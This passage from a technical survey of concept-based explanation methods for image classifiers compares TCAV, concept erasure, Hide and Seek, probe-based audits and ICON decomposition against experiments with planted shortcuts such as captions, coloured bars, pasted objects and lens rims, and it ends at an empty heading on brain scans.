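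Erogullari and colleagues measured such damage for concept activation vectors. Vectors for concepts that occur together in photographs of celebrities, such as beards and moustaches, pointed in similar directions. The researchers stamped a date onto 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and trained a network to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half the pictures with a date and a tenth of those without, so that the two marks tended to occur together. The network learned to use the date as a shortcut and did badly when every test picture had one. Erasing the date's direction improved accuracy on those pictures only slightly and sharply reduced it on ordinary pictures. The researchers then adjusted the vectors to be at right angles to one another while still separating pictures with each concept from pictures without it. Erasing the adjusted date vector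 gave good accuracy on both kinds of test picture.

The adjustment gives the experimenter directions that separate the concepts, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions. The network's later layers may still use a shared direction for both concepts.

Bareeva and colleagues measured the effects of the same kind of erasure using photographs of skin lesions. They removed the networks' directions for bandages, pen marks on the skin and reflections of light, which tend to accompany certain diagnoses, and then tested the networks on photographs that contained none of the three.

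| Network | Accuracy before erasure | Accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% |

These photographs contained nothing to remove, so the whole loss is collateral damage. The erasure also had little of its intended effect. In ResNet18, it reduced the share of a relevance heatmap that fell on the bandages, marks and reflections only from 9.1% to 8.2%. Bareeva and colleagues found that clean photographs vary considerably along the direction for reflections, and that pale skin and white patches, which may be useful for a diagnosis, score high on it. Among the computer-generated birds, one of the two classes scored high on the direction for the green box. Erasing that direction cut ResNet18's accuracy on birds without a box from 98.8% to 40.1%.

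Bareeva and colleagues' remedy is to erase a direction only when a detector finds the unwanted object in the picture, which kept ResNet18's accuracy on the clean skin photographs at 83.0%. This helps with repairing a model but not with a removal test, which uses the pictures that contain the concept. Bareeva and colleagues note that erasure may still damage valid features in those pictures. The clean photographs can serve as a control. If erasing the direction for "bandage" changes the output as much on photographs without bandages as on photographs with them, the change isn't evidence that the model uses bandages.

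## Experiments that control how well a concept predicts the label

Removing a concept is much easier when researchers added it to the pictures themselves. They still have each picture without it, so they don't need to erase or repaint anything. They can also choose how often the concept appears with each class, train a network on those pictures, and measure how much the network relies on the concept. They can then check an explanation method's scores against that measurement.

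### Captions and letter tags

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind in the paper that introduced TCAV. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and added a caption at the bottom of each naming what it showed, such as "cab". They then made versions of the dataset by replacing a set share of the captions with random words, such as "rabbit", and trained four networks on different versions. A network can classify the pictures from the captions alone if every caption is right, but it has to use the photographs if every caption is random.

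Each network was tested on photographs without captions to find out what it had learned. All four did well on cabs, however reliable the captions had been in training. For cucumbers, accuracy was higher in networks trained with less reliable captions. The TCAV score for the photographed object followed the same pattern. It was high for cabs in all four networks, and for cucumbers it rose as the captions became less reliable.

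Kim and colleagues call their reference approximate, and it has two weaknesses. First, accuracy without captions shows whether the network can classify the photograph alone, but a network that can recognise cabs this way can still use the caption when there is one. Model A in the previous section, which uses two cues and needs only one, would pass this test and appear to ignore captions. Second, the network trained with a correct caption on every picture was never trained on a picture without one, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliarity with such pictures.

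In the same experiment, fifty people looked at heatmaps for two of the networks and rated how important the photograph and the caption were to each network. They picked the more important one 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) used the same three classes but tagged pictures with letters instead of captions. Zebras got a "Z" in a purple square, taxis a "T" in a magenta one and cucumbers a "C" in a cyan one, with the size and position of the square varying at random. The paper trained five networks, each on a dataset with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures. Every test picture had the wrong tag, with the Z on taxis, the T on cucumbers and the C on zebras. This is a harder test than leaving the tag out, because a network that relies on tags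 will predict the wrong class.

Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks labelled as taxis. It stayed high for taxis in every network except the one whose training pictures were all tagged.

The networks made little use of the Z. The one trained on fully tagged pictures labelled anything without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. Erasing the Z from a zebra picture would therefore have had no effect on this network, even though it was using the tags to tell the classes apart. This also makes the taxi result harder to interpret. The wrongly tagged taxis carried the Z, so they had no misleading cue that the networks responded to. High accuracy on them shows that a network could recognise a taxi without a T, but not that it would still have done so if the picture had carried a conflicting tag that it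 used.

TCAV did worse here than in the caption experiment. For the network trained without tags, it correctly gave high scores to the objects and neutral or negative scores to the tags. For the other four networks, it gave high scores to both objects and tags, although the networks differed greatly in how often a wrong tag misled them. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV counting only whether each effect is positive or negative, and not whether the taxi or the T raises the "taxi" score more.

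The paper's own method measures the size of a concept's effect. It adds up the gradients along a path from all-zero activations to the picture's activations, and gives more weight to the parts of the layer that the concept activates. Its scores for cucumbers and the T closely followed the accuracy figures, and its score for the Z in the fully tagged network was close to zero.

### Coloured bars, pasted objects and blonde hair

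Goyal and colleagues measured the causal concept effect, the average change in output when only the concept changes. Each picture in their simplest dataset shows a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. They trained small networks on datasets with different mixtures of colours, then switched the colour of each test bar and recorded how much the output changed.

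For a more realistic version, they pasted an object cut from one photograph onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place. They then took a network already trained to classify scenes and trained it to tell the two rooms apart. Finally, they used photographs of celebrities, with the person's gender as the class and blonde hair as the concept, and selected the training pictures to create the skew they wanted. They had no exact copy of each face with different hair, so they generated one with StarGAN, a network that edits attributes of faces. The reference effect for hair is therefore an estimate.

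For each of the two classes, the table gives the share of training pictures that have the concept: red for horizontal and vertical bars, the object for bathrooms and showers, and blonde hair for women and men. The column for generated pairs gives Goyal and colleagues' estimate from pictures made with their generator, with and without the concept. The plain difference, as before, compares pictures that have the concept with pictures that don't.

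| Concept | Share in each class | Reference effect | Generated pairs | Plain difference | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
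| Pasted object | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.152 | 0.755 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.376 | 0.953 |
| Blonde hair | 98% / 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.706 | 1.000 |
| Blonde hair | 95% / 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.642 | 0.978 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.752 | 1.000 |

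With a 60/40 split, the bar network did not use colour at all. With a 99/1 split, flipping the colour changed its output by 0.58 on average, even though orientation still gave the right answer for every bar. TCAV scored colour at 0.76 for the network that did not use it and at 1.00 for the network that did. The results for objects and hair are similar. Blonde hair has a TCAV score of 0.755 even where its reference effect is only 0.049.

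The plain difference does no better, and a calculation for the bars shows why. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the test pictures have the same skew as the training pictures, and a network classifies every bar correctly without using colour. With a 60/40 split, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal, so the network's average output for "horizontal" differs by 0.20 between the colours. Goyal and colleagues report 0.21. With a 99/1 split, the same calculation gives 0.98, and they report 1.00. An accurate network will produce roughly these figures whether or not it uses colour, because they follow from the skew in the dataset.

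Estimates from the generated pairs were within about 0.06 of the exact effect in all eight rows for bars and objects. A second version of the method, which compares an original picture with a generated copy, was much less accurate. For the bars, it gave 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58, and 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. For blonde hair, however, it agreed with the StarGAN reference to within 0.01 in every row. Both of these estimates compare a real photograph with an edited one, so they may share an error, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The hair reference also rises slightly between the 98/2 and 95/5 splits, although one would expect it to fall, so small differences between rows mean little.

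Goyal and colleagues also coloured handwritten digits, giving each digit its own typical colour and varying how closely the pictures kept to it. They measured the average change across the ten class probabilities when the colour changed. This can't exceed 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes only two of the ten. The effect of colour ranged from 0.094 in the most skewed dataset to 0.058 in the least skewed, compared with 0.152 for changing the digit itself. Colour therefore had more than 60% of the digit's effect in the most skewed dataset and more than a third in the least skewed.

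### When a network adopts the cue

The strength of the correlation only partly explains whether a network uses a concept. In another run with the bars, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, but the network still learned to ignore colour when it had enough training data. The bathroom network used the pasted object even at 60/40. Goyal and colleagues had picked bathrooms and showers because the network found those two scenes the hardest to tell apart. When the classes were easy to distinguish, they found that networks learned to ignore the object and its effect was zero.

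Some reliance on a weak cue is reasonable in a hard task. Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a bathroom or a shower, and an object appears in 60% of bathrooms and 40% of showers. Seeing the object makes "bathroom" 60% likely and not seeing it makes "bathroom" 40% likely, so the object should ideally change the predicted probability by 0.20. If the photograph already looks 90% likely to be a bathroom, the two figures are 93% and 86%, a change of only 0.07. The measured average of 0.13 could therefore come from a network that sensibly used the object in many doubtful cases, or from one that gave it too much weight. In the bars experiment, orientation always determines the class, so colour should ideally have no effect at any split, and the effect of 0.58 at 99/1 shows that the network used colour as a shortcut.

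*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) changed the backgrounds of images and found that reliance on a feature depends on its availability, meaning how easily a network can pick it up, as well as on how well it predicts the label. This held even in models pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The type of network and the training procedure also matter. Goyal and colleagues found larger effects of colour on digits in a deep network than in one with two convolutional layers. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) reports that convolutional networks with low learning rates were slower to depend entirely on shortcuts, while vision transformers almost entirely ignored the distinctive image features when a shortcut was present.

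A network may therefore not use a planted cue, so a careful experiment has to check whether it does. *Hide and Seek* planted a shortcut at eleven rates from 0% to 100% and measured the difference in accuracy with and without it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) first tested each sound classifier on recordings with and without the planted sound to see whether it had learned the shortcut. A correct explanation should mention the planted sound if the classifier has learned the shortcut, and the class's own sound otherwise.

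### Whether the comparison is fair to TCAV

Comparing a TCAV score of 0.76 with an effect of 0.00 makes TCAV look worse than it is. A neutral TCAV score is 0.5, so 0.76 is only about halfway between neutral and the maximum. A score of 1.00 also does not mean that the concept changes the output by 1.

Goyal and colleagues don't always distinguish between the scales. They report that TCAV scored the importance of colour as zero when colour was evenly balanced across the bars, and they count this as the right answer. On the usual scale, a score of 0 normally means that a step towards red lowers the output on every picture. Schnoor and colleagues point out that it can also mean that the output doesn't respond to the step, because the score treats zero and negative sensitivities alike.

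Within each group of rows in the table, the networks with larger effects mostly have higher TCAV scores. This is weak evidence that TCAV ranks networks by how much they use a concept, because the networks in each group differ only in the skew of their training data. The plain difference, which can be computed without knowing whether the network uses the concept, rises with the effect almost as regularly. The 90/10 bars are a better test, and there TCAV ranked a network that ignored colour above one that relied on it. The 90/10 network got a score of 1.0 for colour, while the 98/2 network, which had a colour effect of 0.47, got 0.96.

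Goyal and colleagues suspect that TCAV gave misleading results because colour was correlated with class, as would happen if the vector for "red" were entangled with "horizontal". But correlation can't be the whole explanation, because TCAV also assigns importance to concepts the model doesn't use when they are uncorrelated with the class.

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify the orientation of bars whose colour varied independently of orientation. The network classified every test picture correctly and did not rely on colour. Its activations still encoded colour, though, and TCAV's significance test identified colour as important in two of the three layers. The derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but the TCAV score doesn't take size into account. When the researchers refitted the concept vectors on different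 samples, the scores for irrelevant concepts tended to be 0 or 1 rather than near 0.5.

Their remedy resembles the one in Visual-TCAV. They add up the gradients between a baseline, such as a black picture, and the real picture, then average the resulting amounts over the class instead of counting signs. For the orientation network, this gave colour a score close to zero, and orientation accounted for about half of the predicted probability in either direction. But the averages can shrink to almost nothing in wide layers when the user has few concept pictures. Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, co-wrote both this paper and Goyal's.

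The experiments with bars show that a high TCAV score is poor evidence that a network uses the concept, even allowing for the difference in scale.

### Objects pasted on scenes

The best results for TCAV come from BAM, the dataset that supplied Goyal's pasted objects. Yang and Kim (2019) describe it in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions onto ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The dataset has 100,000 pictures, and each kind of object appears equally often in each kind of scene. Yang and Kim trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

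Leaving out the object cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the same as guessing (10%). The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. An explanation method should therefore give objects a much higher score in the object network than in the scene network. TCAV showed the largest gap of the methods tested.

A larger gap isn't always better. Schrouff and colleagues point out that a concept should ideally get a TCAV score of 1 in a network that depends on it and 0.5 in one that ignores it, so the ideal gap is 0.5. A larger gap would mean that the ignored concept scored below the neutral 0.5. When they repeated the test with BAM, the scores for ignored concepts again tended to be 0 or 1, and the gaps differed from 0.5. Yang and Kim averaged each score over the layers that passed the significance test, which may have smoothed out such extremes.

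Yang and Kim also varied how informative an object was. They pasted a dog into every picture of one to ten scenes, always including bamboo forests, and trained a new scene network for each number of scenes. The dog identifies the scene when it appears only in bamboo forests, and it becomes less informative as more scenes include it, until it is no help when every scene does. They measured each network's accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

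| Number of scenes with dogs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The last column is a control. Every picture in that training set had a dog, so the dog carried no information about the scene, but a bamboo forest without a dog was still unfamiliar to the network. Accuracy fell by only two points, so unfamiliarity probably explains little of the 19-point loss in the first column.

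The loss was 14 to 21 points when the dog appeared in up to six scenes, and almost nothing when it appeared in seven or more. Yang and Kim describe the loss as generally shrinking as the dog becomes more common, but these figures look more like a step. TCAV's scores correlated most strongly with the losses, closely followed by those of Grad-CAM, a heatmap method. The scores of most other heatmap methods changed much less from one network to the next.

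This is evidence in TCAV's favour, though the choice of concept pictures probably helped. The vector for "dog" was computed from 100 pictures with dogs and 100 without, all drawn from the collection in which dogs are equally common in every scene, so it was unlikely to point towards bamboo. Somebody auditing a network with pictures from its own skewed training data would lack that protection. The test is also modest, because the ten networks' losses fall into two groups, and any score that was high for the first six networks and low for the last four would correlate well with the losses.

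In another test, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into a scene and adjusted its pixels until the network's outputs barely changed, while keeping the dog recognisable. Most heatmap methods still gave much more importance to the dog's region in over 80% of the pictures. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. The test doesn't apply to TCAV, which scores whole classes.

### Shortcuts that remain encoded in a network trained without them

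Schrouff's orientation network encoded colour without needing it. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (ICML 2026) found that shortcuts were also encoded without being needed, in a benchmark built to study spurious correlations. The study took a model trained on data containing a shortcut and used automated concept discovery to find visual patterns that might correspond to the shortcut. These patterns predicted the label in the biased data but not after the data changed.

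The study then looked for the same patterns, defined by the same examples, in a model trained without the bias, and found them. This model's activations separated pictures with the patterns from pictures without them, and the patterns still occupied coherent regions of the image. They also predicted the label again when the test data had the original skew.

The model had not changed between the two sets of test data, so the renewed link between pattern and label came from the pictures. If an audit used pictures with this link, a method that looks for directions in the activations that predict the label could report a shortcut the model never learned to rely on. In *ICON Decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize methods that test one concept at a time for flagging concepts that merely correlate with the outcome.

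Finding a shortcut's pattern in a model is thus a reason to intervene on it, as *Representation Is Not Reliance* does. Weakening the patterns changed how much predictions relied on them, and the interventions located the shortcut in particular regions of the image. The patterns were traceable through most of the network and faded only in the final stage, where the model pools information from across the image before classifying it. A test on an early layer would therefore find them easily, regardless of what the final stage did with them.

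### What planted shortcuts leave out

A planted shortcut is usually a single visible feature with a clear edge, but a natural one may not be. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that most methods for studying shortcuts assume people can see the cue, which may not be true in medical images. A difference in scanner settings might slightly change every pixel, so researchers could not cut it out and paste it into another image. They would also be unable to make an exact copy of the image without the concept, and such copies are what make these experiments so informative.

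Natural cues also come in groups. A real bathroom may have a towel, a mirror and a tiled wall, and a network that loses one cue can use another. In Goyal's bathroom images, the pasted object was the only cue that the experimenters had skewed, and because it was always in the same place, the network could learn to detect it there. A large effect in those images is therefore weak evidence of how the same network would respond to a towel in a real bathroom.

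Some experiments exaggerate the correlation on purpose. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) matches each class of bird perfectly with a background, so the labels give the network no reason to learn one rather than the other. The paper describes this as a deliberately simplified setting. Ordinary datasets usually contain exceptions, and the 90/10 bars show that a network can learn from them to ignore the cue. In Ghorbani's basketball photographs, 48 of 50 contain a jersey, which is similar to the skewed end of Goyal's table, but how useful the jersey is as a cue also depends on how many pictures of other sports contain one and how hard those sports are to tell from basketball. Experiments with planted shortcuts show that a network can adopt a cue under given conditions, but not how often networks trained on ordinary data have done so.

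Yang and Kim admit that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct explanations of real photographs, but argue that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. This is a reasonable warning, but a method can also do worse on a toy task than on a real one. In a small network with two classes, the gradient may point in nearly the same direction for every picture, which pushes TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. In a large network with a thousand classes, the gradient's sign along the concept direction may vary more between pictures, making the scores less extreme. The size of TCAV's errors on the bars is therefore a poor guide to their size elsewhere, and measuring them on ordinary photographs requires removing concepts that the experimenters didn't add.

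## Whether explanation scores match measured reliance

Tokas and colleagues tested explanation methods on ordinary photographs of faces and everyday scenes. They blacked out one concept at a time, recorded how much each classifier's output changed, and checked which methods ranked the concepts in the same order as those changes. Their own method, Hide and Seek, matched that order best in every comparison, ahead of TCAV and post-hoc concept bottlenecks. However, the test favored Hide and Seek because that method also works by masking.

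### How Hide and Seek scores a concept

The user gives Hide and Seek a concept in words, such as "smiling", and a collection of unlabelled pictures. The method needs the classifier's outputs but not its activations. It finds the concept in the pictures using SigLIP, a vision-language model that turns text and pictures into vectors, with pictures close to the descriptions that fit them.

1. SigLIP turns a phrase such as "a photo of a person smiling" into a vector. Hide and Seek subtracts the average vector of a large set of words, because texts and pictures occupy different regions of SigLIP's space. It then adjusts the vectors for all the listed concepts until they are at right angles, so that "bald" and "male", for example, no longer overlap.
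2. It retrieves the 50 pictures that lie closest to the concept's vector.
3. It cuts each picture into square patches and selects those whose similarity to the concept is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average. This is usually about 7% of the patches.
4. It fills the selected patches in seven ways, including black, white, blur, noise and reversed colours. It keeps the version in which the change in SigLIP's picture vector points most nearly along the concept's vector.
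5. It runs the classifier on the original and the masked picture. The fall in the probability of the class is the concept's score for that picture.

The score for a whole dataset is the average fall in probability when a concept is hidden, divided by the standard deviation of that fall across the pictures. Tokas and colleagues divide by the standard deviation to lower the scores of concepts that SigLIP cannot locate reliably. But this can also rank a shortcut that decides some predictions and has no effect on others below a cue that slightly affects every prediction. For example, if hiding one concept lowers the probability by 0.02 on average with a standard deviation of 0.01, its score is 2. If hiding another lowers it by 0.30 on average with a standard deviation of 0.30, its score is only 1.

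The choice of fill has a similar weakness because it is based on what hides the concept from SigLIP, and the classifier under study may still detect what remains.

### Agreement with the effect of masking

Tokas and colleagues trained networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to predict the labels "male" and "attractive". For each of 26 concepts, they blacked out the concept's annotated region in 100 pictures and used the average drop in probability as the reference score. For everyday scenes, they used COCO-Stuff, with 20 classes and 103 concepts, and automatic tools detected and outlined the concepts. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the reference scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column shows the best result from three post-hoc bottlenecks, each built on a different image encoder.

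| Pictures and network | Hide and Seek | TCAV | Best post-hoc bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 0.615 | 0.319 | 0.208 |
| Faces, vision transformer | 0.507 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| Faces, ConvNeXt | 0.421 | 0.192 | 0.291 |
| Scenes, ResNet-18 | 0.315 | 0.030 | 0.168 |
| Scenes, vision transformer | 0.342 | 0.085 | 0.211 |
| Scenes, ConvNeXt | 0.257 | 0.117 | 0.214 |

On the scenes, even the best method's ranking matches the reference only loosely. Its rank correlation is 0.315, so one ranking accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. TCAV's correlation is 0.030, which is close to no agreement.

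Hide and Seek's lead over the other methods is hard to interpret because it and the reference can have the same errors. Hiding a concept that covers much of a face also removes a lot of other evidence, which may lower the output even if the classifier doesn't use that concept. Both would then give the concept a high score. Neither subtracts the effect of masking an equal area elsewhere, which would correct for this. TCAV estimates the response to a tiny step in the activations, so its low correlations show that it predicts the effect of black patches poorly, but are weaker evidence that it is wrong about what the network uses.

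Tokas and colleagues also compared encoders and settings by their agreement with the same reference, and the choice of encoder made a large difference. With OpenCLIP-H in place of SigLIP, the correlation for faces and ResNet-18 was at most 0.354. It fell to 0.186 without the two adjustments to the concept vectors, below TCAV's 0.319. The source of the retrieved pictures mattered less. SigLIP's correlations were 0.571 and 0.463 using pictures from two other face collections.

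Bad labels may have held back the competing methods on the scenes. TCAV and one of the bottlenecks learned their concepts from labelled examples in a bank of 170 concepts drawn from the Broden dataset, while Hide and Seek doesn't use these labels. Tokas and colleagues looked at the concepts that SigLIP recognised worst and found that 27 had wrong labels, including "beak", "mouth" and "street". They dropped these 27, but a search that starts from the worst cases can easily miss milder errors.

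### The planted colour block

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that masking on both sides might inflate their correlations. They address this with the experiment in which they planted a shortcut at eleven rates. The shortcut was a solid block in a fixed position, with a different colour for each class. They measured a network's reliance on it without masking, by how much accuracy the network lost when the block was missing. As this reliance grows, real concepts such as smiles should matter less, so a method's average score for them should fall. In the table, 1 means the average fell exactly in step with the growing reliance, and a negative value means it tended to rise as reliance grew.

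| Method | Faces | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Post-hoc bottleneck (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek gave a consistent result. Neither of TCAV's values differed significantly from zero. The ResNet-18 bottleneck gave its largest weights to real concepts on the faces at the 100% rate, where the classifier's accuracy on pictures without the block had fallen sharply.

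This experiment is not open to the charge of circularity, but it tests a different claim. It averages over all the real concepts, so a method could rank smiles, hats and glasses in the wrong order and still do well, as long as its scores fell overall. The methods also never scored the block itself. A user who suspected nothing would not think to enter "coloured block" into Hide and Seek, and the experiment doesn't test whether the method would find the block if someone did.

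### Captions and crop fields

Hide and Seek requires only a model's outputs, so it also works on models that don't classify. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten captioning models and 79 kinds of object. For each caption, they added up the probabilities of words such as "he" and "man", subtracted those of words such as "she" and "woman", and measured how the result changed when they hid an object. Neckties were among the 20 most male-leaning objects for nine of the ten models, and toasters were for eight. Cakes were among the 20 most female-leaning objects for seven models, and hair dryers were for six.

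If the models' rankings were random and independent, one or two of the 79 objects would appear in at least six of the ten lists, so the result for hair dryers is weak and the result for ties is strong. But the mask for ties also covers part of a person's chest and clothing, which may also indicate gender.

One model outlines crop fields using two satellite pictures of the same place, one from the planting season and one from the harvest. Hiding areas of "complex cultivation", a patchwork of different crops, in either picture alone hardly changed the output, but hiding them in both changed it considerably. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the model has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that the model can recognise the land from either picture, so one can substitute for the other.

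Hide and Seek can't score concepts without a location, such as lighting, and it may confuse concepts that SigLIP represents alike.

### Concept vectors that follow the background

TCAV's poor results leave it unclear what its concept vectors represent. Users commonly judge a vector by the accuracy of its probe. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that a probe can be accurate partly because it detects whatever surrounds the concept.

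They used a ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with it and 50 without. They then collected 50 pictures without a horse, for example, that the horse probe had classified as containing one, and trained a "false-positive" probe to separate these from other pictures without horses. On new pictures with and without the object, the false-positive probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The cosine similarity between an object's two probe vectors averaged 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

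Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the object. The experiment can't quite support that, because the second probe was trained on the ordinary probe's mistakes. If the ordinary probe relied only on legs and manes, its mistakes would include cows and dogs, and a probe trained on those mistakes would also learn to detect legs. The two vectors would then be similar, and both would recognise horses fairly well, even though neither used the scenery.

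Their test with new backgrounds is more convincing. They cut the objects out of the test pictures and placed them on random scenes that didn't contain the concept. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for ordinary probes and from 80.4% to 53.5% for vectors computed by subtracting average activations, where guessing gives 50%. The artificial look of the pictures may explain some of the loss, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% on the same pictures.

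A high TCAV score for "horse" could thus partly reflect the effect of pasture. But the vectors do carry some information about their concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" across the thousand classes that the network distinguishes. A step towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to the neutral 50% for most other classes. At several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out, even though concepts are usually easier to separate there. Choosing the layer with the most accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee a good vector.

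### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues developed ICON to divide credit among concepts instead of scoring each one alone. An auditor runs a few hundred labelled pictures through the network and builds two tables. One contains the activations at a chosen layer, and the other contains each picture's concept labels and correct answer (the outcome). Partial least squares, a statistical technique, then finds a weighted combination of each table's columns so that the two combinations vary together as strongly as possible. It subtracts this pattern and repeats the search until a new pattern adds less than 1% of the total association.

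ICON then divides each pattern's variance among the concepts and the outcome. They enter a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight, and each gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones left unexplained. Adding up over all the patterns gives

$$\sum_k \text{share}(c_k) + \text{unexplained share} = 1$$

where the $c_k$ are the concepts and the outcome.

Suppose a pattern in the activations matches the diagnosis exactly, and a mark on the photographs correlates with the diagnosis at 0.6. Taken alone, the mark explains $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the pattern's variance. ICON enters the diagnosis first, which explains all of the variance and leaves none for the mark to explain. This result is correct if the network ignores the mark.

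But the rule also exaggerates small differences. If the pattern is the sum of the mark and the diagnosis in equal parts, whichever enters first gets 80% and the other gets 20%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose the rule to keep false alarms low because the data cannot show which variable the shared variance belongs to. As a result, the rule may credit the outcome with variance that belongs to a shortcut if the two nearly always occur together in the audit set.

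A concept's share of variance also doesn't measure its causal effect. For example, suppose a layer has ten equally variable activations, nine that follow colour and one that follows shape. If the output depends only on the shape activation, colour gets 90% of the layer's variance but has no effect on the output. Rane and colleagues therefore advise following a concept's share from layer to layer, because a large share that persists into the output scores is better evidence of use than a large share in the middle of the network. They leave open when the shares can be interpreted causally, and recommend follow-up tests for any concept that ICON picks out.

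### ICON on simulated pictures

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated pictures for which they had specified every cause. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the pictures, and many of the other 85 correlated with one of those 15. The researchers trained 90 networks and measured each concept's true share of a layer's variance by calculating how much the activations would vary if only that concept changed. A method's error is the fraction of the total that it assigns to the wrong concepts.

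In the two hidden layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance linear probes assigned to irrelevant concepts increased by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's scores for them hardly changed. Part of the gap between ICON and the probes and CAVs comes from scale, because probe and CAV scores aren't designed to measure shares of variance.

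In the hidden layers, the reference measures what a layer encodes. In the earlier of the two hidden layers, concepts that were visible in the picture but irrelevant to the answer accounted for between 72% and 84% of the true importance. At the output, where the reference comes closest to measuring use, these concepts accounted for 1% to 2%. ICON no longer had the lowest error there. A standard regression measure, the drop in explained variance from leaving a concept out, had an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15.

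### A shortcut that exists only in the audit set

The test on skin photographs comes closer to a real audit. Rane and colleagues pasted the rim of a microscope lens onto 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures and trained a separate network on each version of the dataset. They measured reliance on the rim as the difference in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for nine diagnoses, between test pictures with and without it. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with the rim on 10% of melanoma pictures to 7.0 for the one trained with it on 90%. Only the melanoma pictures differ between the two test sets, so a 7-point difference in the nine-class average means a difference of about 63 points in accuracy on melanoma.

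At the output, ICON's score for the lens rose with this reliance, from almost nothing to 43% of the combined score for all artefacts and diagnoses. This percentage excludes unexplained variance, which for the 40% network was about 42% at the output and 80% or more in the hidden layers.

In the more revealing test, the researchers audited the network trained without any lenses on sets of pictures in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The linear probe's score rose with the correlation to 12%, about twice an even share among the 18 artefacts and diagnoses. Scores based on CAVs stayed high throughout. The network was the same in every audit, so the probe's rising score came from the choice of pictures.

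Rane and colleagues found the same pattern between two artefacts when they stamped a time onto some of the pictures with lenses and audited the network trained with lenses on 40% of melanomas. No network had trained on pictures with the timestamp. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1%, while the TCAV-based score varied between 0.5% and 11% across audit sets.

In both tests, Rane and colleagues infer from the training data that the correct answer is zero. A network that has never encountered a lens can't have learned it as a shortcut, but a dark ring around a lesion might still affect its output, as other unfamiliar edits do. Comparing the outputs on each picture with and without the lens would show whether it does. Even if it does, that would not justify the probe's results, because the effect of a lens on a given picture doesn't depend on how many other pictures in the audit set have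 one.

### Two audits of brain scans

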